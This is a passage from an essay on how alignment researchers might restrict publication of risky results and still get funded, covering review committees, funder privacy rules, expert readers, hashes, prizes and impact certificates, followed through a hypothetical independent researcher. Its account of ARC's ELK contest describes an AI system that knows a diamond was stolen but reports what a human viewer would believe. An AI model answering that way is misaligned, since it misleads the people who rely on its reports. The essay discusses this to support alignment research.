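- Researchers should state what their paper contributes, what consequences it might have, and how much computing power it took.
- They should discuss possible consequences with colleagues as a matter of course.
- Research leaders should review risks early, while a project is still easy to change.
- They should praise people who point out risks.
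- Conferences and journals should check whether authors have thought seriously about consequences.
- They should have a separate panel decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

The separate panel is the most important of these for risky results. Ordinary reviewers can judge whether a paper is sound, but judging its risks takes other skills. The panel could ask for redactions, a staged release, or code access for vetted people only. The Partnership on AI also warns against relying only on the risks authors disclose, because authors would then learn to hide them.

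Four of the six recommendations are for research leaders or publishers. A researcher who works alone and posts on a forum has neither, so they can follow only the advice on writing papers and talking to colleagues.

Machine learning researchers were fairly open to review before publication, at least in 2019. That autumn, Zhang and colleagues emailed a survey to 3,030 people with papers at two leading conferences, and 524 answered at least part of it. Of these, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review. The question described such review as serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, which is much milder than a committee with a veto. The answers also predate ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what researchers think now. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, rejected four papers on ethical grounds.

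### Navaie's procedure

The most detailed proposal for alignment research is in the code of research standards that Navaie published in July 2026. Like Conjecture's three levels of secrecy, it sorts material by who may see it, but it has four levels and is meant for the whole field.

| Level | What the researcher does |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Releases the code, the evaluation methods, the overall results and as much data as the law allows |
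| L1, public with redactions | Removes details such as model weights or attack instructions, and records why |
| L2, controlled access | Shares sensitive material with vetted outsiders who agree to terms |
| L3, delayed release | Announces now that the material exists and why it is restricted, and releases it once the risk falls |

A committee must approve each restriction. It includes at least the lead investigator, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. When the knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it still needs a named external reviewer if it claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures. For research that will justify releasing an AI system or making policy, Navaie requires a standing body that keeps minutes, much like a university ethics board.

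The committee signs a form that records who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level applies, and when or under what condition the committee will review the decision. If any of these is missing, the committee has reason to refuse the restriction.

A public log entry then records the level, the kinds of material withheld, the re-evaluation date and the names of the people who signed. Anyone can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent, or that the re-evaluation date has passed. Objections go to a new committee, and at least half of its members had no part in the original decision.

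The procedure makes it much harder to use danger as an excuse for hiding weak work, since named people have to defend each restriction. It also stops restrictions from continuing only because everyone has forgotten them. But anyone who reads the log learns that there is something to find, and one of Kosoy's commenters thought that much of keeping a secret is making sure nobody suspects one. None of the four levels lets a researcher hide that a result exists, so they are poorly suited to ideas that are dangerous as soon as people know they work.

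When each committee has three members, an appeal also raises the number of people who know the result from three to at least five. If each person is 95% likely to keep the secret, the chance that all of them do falls from 86% with three people to 77% with five.

The form asks about misuse, although many alignment researchers worry more about companies training stronger models. A committee could treat such a company as the misuser, but Navaie does not say how to estimate the harm from faster progress. Navaie has tried the code's scoring system on published papers, but reports no trial of the committee procedure.

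### A result from a researcher working alone

Suppose Maya, who lives on a one-year grant, finds a way to trace a model's deceptive answers to the training examples that caused them. Removing those examples makes the model more honest. Her method also shows that the model learns nothing from a third of all its training examples, so a developer could drop them to save money. She wants safety researchers to have the method without helping companies cut their training costs.

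Maya first considers L1, with a paper that describes the tracing method and leaves out the useless examples. But anyone who runs her code on a full set of training data will notice them too. So she chooses L2 and plans to give the code to three vetted researchers while publishing only a short summary of her results on honesty.

| Step | What Maya can do alone | What she needs an institution for |
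|---|---|---|
| Form the committee | Take part as lead investigator | Finding two qualified reviewers and confirming their independence |
| Complete the form | Draft all five parts | Nothing, once she has reviewers to check and sign it |
| Give three researchers access | Send them the code | Vetting them and enforcing the terms |
| Publish the log entry | Post it on her website | A register that she can't quietly edit |
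| Look again after a year | Set the date | Bringing the committee back after her grant has ended |
| Handle an appeal | Explain her reasons | Receiving the objection and choosing new members |

The reviewers' time need not cost much. If two reviewers each spend ten hours on the case at $50 an hour, roughly what $100,000 a year works out to, the total is $1,000, or 1% of a $100,000 grant. Finding suitable people is harder. Many experts on training data work for the companies that would benefit from the saving. Others evaluate grants, so involving them could help Maya when she next applies, but it would also give her a reason to impress them.

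She could adapt OpenAI's sharing agreement from 2019, but she probably couldn't afford to sue anyone who broke it. She also has to word the log entry carefully. A company that read "code for selecting training data" would know where to look, but the public would learn almost nothing from "research code," and someone might appeal.

If the procedure works, Maya ends up with a public record, signed by two named experts, that she produced something worth restricting, which is far better evidence for a funder than her word alone. But the committee judges the work's danger rather than its quality, so if its members accept her claims without testing them, they could certify a method that doesn't work. Navaie would separately require independent replication of a safety claim like hers, or a serious attempt to break it, and Maya would need money and willing researchers for that too.

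The Partnership on AI has suggested a pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, from which a coordinating organisation would choose suitable people for each case. Maya would get her reviewers from this pool. The same organisation could keep the register and arrange appeals, since one small office could do this for many researchers.

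## Paying for research that stays private

Maya still has to persuade a funder to pay for another year. Two experts have signed a statement that her method is too risky to publish in full, but they didn't assess its quality. Most researchers who withhold a result won't have even such a statement, so donors struggle to tell them from people who found nothing. Economists call this asymmetric information, because the researcher knows something the donor doesn't. Sometimes the researcher doesn't know how good the result is either, since an idea that nobody has criticised can seem better than it is.

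A funder who never pays for unseen work pushes researchers to publish results they think are dangerous, but one who takes every researcher's word will soon hear many claims of secret discoveries. Funders could instead ask an expert to read the work, and the made-up numbers below suggest that this would be cheap. Forty grantees say their main result is too risky to publish, and 10 of them have a valuable one. A renewal costs $100,000 and a review costs $1,000, the same as for Maya's committee. The expert readers recognise 8 of the 10 valuable results and wrongly approve 3 of the other 30.

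| The funder's rule | Valuable results funded | Empty claims funded | Total cost | Cost per valuable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renew nobody | 0 | 0 | $0 | n/a |
| Renew everybody | 10 | 30 | $4,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Renew those the readers approve | 8 | 3 | $1,140,000 | $142,500 |

The readers would be worth paying even if they were much less accurate. If they missed half of the valuable results and approved six of the empty claims, each valuable result would cost $228,000.

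### What funders keep private

A private grant is one whose recipient or purpose the funder doesn't publish. It would keep Maya's work on selecting training data out of a public database, where an entry could tip off an AI company. Keeping the grant private doesn't help the funder judge whether her work is good. The table compares the rules of the Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone Commons, Manifund and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds.

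| Funder | What the public can see | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | A database of grants, and totals that include private ones | The recipient and purpose of a private grant |
| Lightcone Commons | No evaluations | Each evaluation, which its author can limit to chosen readers |
| Manifund | Every regrant, with its amount and the reasons for it | Nothing |
| Longview's private funds | A short description of each fund | Reports, which go to large donors |

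The Transformative AI Fund and the grantee decide together whether to keep a grant private. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises public reports that break down all the fund's grants, including private ones, by cause, size and impact. This seems a sensible compromise, but it protects grantees poorly if private grants are rare. If a quarter has only one, readers may be able to work out its size and cause by subtracting the grants in the public database from the totals.

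On Lightcone Commons, an evaluator can keep a written evaluation private, share it with named people, show it to all donors and evaluators, or open it to everyone on the platform except applicants. Every participating donor can read the application, so Maya should leave her method out of it and share the method with one evaluator she trusts. By default, other donors and evaluators can see that evaluator's ranking of projects, so they would see that somebody rates her highly without seeing why.

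Manifund has published details of all 331 grants its regrantors have made. A regrantor who had read Maya's work could still give her money for "research on honesty in AI models" and vouch for her in the public comments, but anyone could then ask what the regrantor had read.

Longview Philanthropy uses different rules for small and large donors. In 2025 its public fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people, or about $690 each, and it publishes an annual report for them. People who give more than $100,000 can use private funds, and Longview says that sending those funds' reports only to donors lets it support confidential projects. According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, one of these private funds backed 18 organisations in its first nine months, and people considering a gift of that size can also ask for its report. This rule selects readers by wealth, so someone who made a fortune at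 an AI company would qualify, and wealth is a poor guide to whether a person can keep a secret.

### Donors who can't see the grants

Donors have to trust a fund that makes private grants, just as the fund has to trust a secretive researcher. EA Funds learned this after it made public reports optional for its grantees in 2021. The reports had deterred some people from applying, for instance because they needed help with their mental health or worried about future employers. EA Funds promised that an individual's choice would very rarely affect the decision, though an established organisation that wanted privacy might have a slightly lower chance of funding.

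Few grantees seem to have taken up the offer. *December 2021*, the Long-Term Future Fund's report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on the second half of that year, covers a round with 34 grantees and mentions two who asked to be left out of it. It lists several others anonymously, with the amount and purpose of each grant.

Some donors were still unhappy, especially after FTX collapsed. One called the fund a "mystery black box" and said for all donors knew, its managers were paying their friends. Another said asking for trust was what a con man would do. A fund manager was hurt by this and replied that he couldn't prove his innocence without a sophisticated audit and information he didn't have. He advised donors who weren't comfortable trusting the managers to give elsewhere. The head of EA Funds added that very few grants were private and that the charity's trustees oversaw the large ones.

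One critic wanted to pay only for public grants. The head of EA Funds answered that this restriction would change nothing, because other donors' money would cover the private ones. This is right as long as the fund has enough unrestricted money. A donor made a better suggestion, which was for the fund to publish the amount and general type of each private grant without naming anyone. The Transformative AI Fund now plans to do something close to this.

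EA Funds also said it referred private grants to private donors so that ordinary donors would not pay for work they could not see. Referrals can also support work that a charity might not be able to fund, because private donors can pay for whatever they like. Bergal and colleagues list two such referrals in late 2021, worth $110,000 together, both of which the fund described publicly. John Wentworth received $50,000 for research so open-ended that some of it might have fallen outside what a charity could fund. The other $60,000 went mainly towards independent study, whose public benefit is hard to prove. A charity could have the same difficulty proving the public benefit of results that almost nobody will read.

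### Trusted readers

The made-up readers at the start of this section were fairly accurate, but a funder has to find such people and combine their opinions. Open Philanthropy tried one way to do this for several of its largest grantees. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a group of staff and trusted outside advisers who read material from each organisation, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy averaged their votes, and it ended the committee in February 2022.

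In 2020 the committee's votes set the size of a $7.7 million grant to MIRI, which was then keeping most of its research private. Open Philanthropy published the amount. It is unclear whether the committee members read any of the private results. A MIRI employee has since said that the research push of 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing but was still the right bet. Both may be true, since most ambitious research fails. Outsiders can't check whether it was the right bet, because they don't know what the project looked like at the time.

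Averaging the members' proposed grants works badly when only one of them has read the result. If that member would give Maya $100,000 and each of four colleagues who haven't read it would give her $20,000, she gets $36,000. The S-process suits her better because one enthusiastic evaluator with enough budget can pay for the whole year.

Every extra reader might also leak the result. Maya can avoid this risk by asking the funder to consult the three vetted researchers who already have her code. They are well placed to judge whether it works, but the funder should choose which of them to ask, because Maya picked all three.

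Donors also need a way to tell which readers judge private work accurately and which overrate it because they are friends with the researcher. A fund could ask its readers to predict in writing how important each withheld result will look in three years. Some of those results will be public by then, so the fund could check the predictions and stop consulting readers who were usually wrong.

### Past work and public projects

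Funders can support secret research without reading it by judging the researcher instead. In late 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $90,000 to an anonymous researcher for six months of alignment work. In its one-sentence public explanation, the fund cited the researcher's strong track record. The grant's rate of $180,000 a year was well above the fund's typical stipend. The fund's managers were also happy to recommend open-ended support for Wentworth because his earlier research had impressed them.

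This reveals nothing and takes the funder little time, but it only works for people who already have a record. A researcher known only as Gurkenglas got $14,125 in the same round to spend three months on a tool for understanding neural networks. The manager thought the idea was speculative and wanted to renew the grant if the results were promising. Even an established researcher's record goes out of date. If a researcher last published in 2023, a funder in 2026 has little idea what they have done since.

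Researchers can keep their record current by working on public and private projects at the same time. If Maya spends half the year on each, the funder can judge the public half as usual and risks only about $50,000 on work it can't see. The public half also gives some evidence about the private half, because a researcher who produces much less than half a year's worth of public work probably hasn't worked hard on the private project either.

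Researchers can still disclose some information about their private work. A potential donor to MIRI suggested that it could at least disclose how many hours it had spent on dangerous projects, what kind of projects they were, whether they were still running, and any effects it could point to. Maya could report that she spent 800 hours on a method for making models more honest and finished in July. She could lie about this, but a specific claim is easier to check later than a vague one.

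The MIRI employee replied that secrecy was not the reason MIRI doesn't publish full lists of its work. The employee explained MIRI's preference for donors who didn't ask it to justify every project by repeating a colleague's joke that wages are for people who can show the value of an hour's work, and everyone else needs a salary. Independent researchers on six-month grants are closer to wage earners, because they have to show the value of their work over short periods.

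### Proving later what someone knew

Maya can publish a hash of her file, a short string that can later prove how old the file is. This won't help with her next renewal, but it could help with later ones. If a company publishes the same finding in 2028, she can release the file, show that she had the finding two years earlier, and add it to her public record.

If the hidden file contains only a short sentence, someone could guess likely sentences and compute their hashes until one matched the published hash. Maya can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it. A dishonest researcher could also publish hashes of 50 different guesses and later reveal only the one that came true. Funders should give credit only to people who keep all their hashes in one numbered public list and eventually reveal the files behind most of them.

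### Prizes and bounties

Funders can also wait until the work is finished and pay for the result. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting an AI system to report what it knows. In ARC's main example, an AI system predicts what a security camera pointed at a diamond will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put up a screen with a fake picture of it. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone but, when asked, say what a person watching the video would believe.

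The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for any training method that survived all the counterexamples ARC had already published. An entry could win without solving the problem if it forced the judges to think of a new objection.

Sam Marks, who won $20,000, proposed penalising a system whose answers change suddenly when the world has barely changed. For example, the thief might put up the screen faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. An honest system would describe the last two thefts in almost the same way, but a system that repeats what a viewer would believe would switch from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's new objection was that a small change inside an AI system can stand for a large change in the world, just as adding the word "not" reverses a sentence, so an honest system's answers might jump too.

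A jury can apply this test without publishing anything. Entrants sent the Alignment Research Center (ARC) their proposals in shared documents. ARC did not post all of them, and it paid $10,000 to a winner it identified only as P. But everyone who entered gave ARC permission to publish their idea with credit, and ARC reserved the right to post an idea that several people had submitted, along with a counterexample that later entries had to overcome. In a fully private contest, people would waste time on ideas that the jury had already refuted for somebody else.

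Contests are also an unreliable source of income. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. That averages about $1,400 per proposal, or 28 hours of work at $50 an hour. ARC mainly wanted to help people understand the problem, so it probably didn't expect anyone to live on the prizes. The judges admitted that their standards had been slightly inconsistent and that they had no doubt made mistakes, which they had no time to correct.

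Outsiders could at least check some of ARC's decisions because they were public. For example, ARC would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 but ruled him ineligible because he sat on its board. If a private jury gave money to a board member, outsiders wouldn't know.

A bounty promises a fixed sum for a result that the funder describes in advance, such as a way around a particular safeguard. A jury can often check such a result privately and quickly. But the funder has to announce what it wants, and the announcement could point other people towards the same weakness. No funder would have offered a bounty for Maya's discovery either, because nobody knew there was anything to find.

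### Retroactive funding and impact certificates

Retroactive funding pays for finished work that no contest or bounty asked for. ARC gave $11,000 to four people who had proposed ideas before its contest began. Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on the future of AI awarded $50,000 to each of the best essays, and Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament that hadn't been part of the contest. The institute could easily wait to be paid because it had separately received $6.3 million in grants for its future research, but independent researchers often can't wait.

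Funders also have to decide who deserves credit. In the comments on Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one of the four early recipients estimated that they would have been half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and asked ARC to give him a quarter of their prize. The recipient could do this because Viteri's comment was public. When research is private, contributors may never learn that someone else was paid for work they helped with.

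Valuing a withheld result is harder still, because it has helped almost nobody yet. A jury could pay for how useful the result is to the few people who have it, or for the quality of the research. Danger is a reason to judge the work in private, but the jury should not pay extra for danger, since that would encourage people to look for dangerous results.

An impact certificate lets a researcher sell the credit for a piece of work before a funder decides what the work is worth. An investor buys the certificate and hopes to sell it later to a retroactive funder at a higher price. The investor bears the risk that the funder pays nothing. In 2017, Christiano offered to buy up to half of the credit for finished work, which was a simple version of this arrangement without the investor.

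Certificates work poorly for private research. Anyone thinking of buying one will want to know the result, so each failed sale leaves another person who knows it. The investor can also profit from telling people about the result if that persuades a funder to pay more.

Retroactive funding can even reward work that does harm on average. Suppose a project is equally likely to do $200,000 worth of good or $400,000 worth of harm. On average it does $100,000 worth of harm, but an investor can expect to make up to $100,000, because a funder pays if the project goes well and the investor owes nothing if it goes badly. A retroactive funder can fix this by paying only what the project seemed to be worth before anyone knew how it would turn out, which in this case is nothing.

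### Maya's renewal under two schemes

Maya makes her discovery in the seventh month of her one-year grant. The examples below use made-up amounts and odds to show how she might try to continue, first with a private grant and then with a retroactive one.

| Month | Private grant after expert review | Payment by a yearly private jury |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Maya applies, and the fund asks two of the people who have her code to review it | Maya submits her result |
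| 11 | The fund approves another $100,000 | She waits |
| 12 | Her old grant ends and the new one begins | Her grant ends, and she sells 20% of the credit to an investor for $20,000 |
| 16 | She is four months into her next project | The jury values her result at $150,000, of which she keeps $120,000 |

If the fund approves Maya's private grant, she has no gap in income, and the public sees the grant only as part of a total. The fund risks paying for a second year that produces nothing, while the reviewers could misjudge Maya's first year and reject her. If they turn her down in month 11, she has one month of pay left while she looks for something else.

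The jury may pay the researcher more than a grant would, but she has to get through four months without one. She needs $4,500 a month, or $18,000 in total, so she sells an investor 20% of the credit. If the jury has an 80% chance of paying $150,000, that share is worth $24,000 on average, so $20,000 is a fair price given the risk. The investor would have to either trust the jury or read her result, and she would rather the investor trusted the jury.

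There is a one in five chance that the jury pays nothing. The investor then loses $20,000, and Maya has no income and almost no savings. She could immediately publish her result to impress another funder. If the jury wants her to keep the result private, it could pay $18,000 in month 12 to everyone whose entry passes a quick first reading, and subtract this from any later award.
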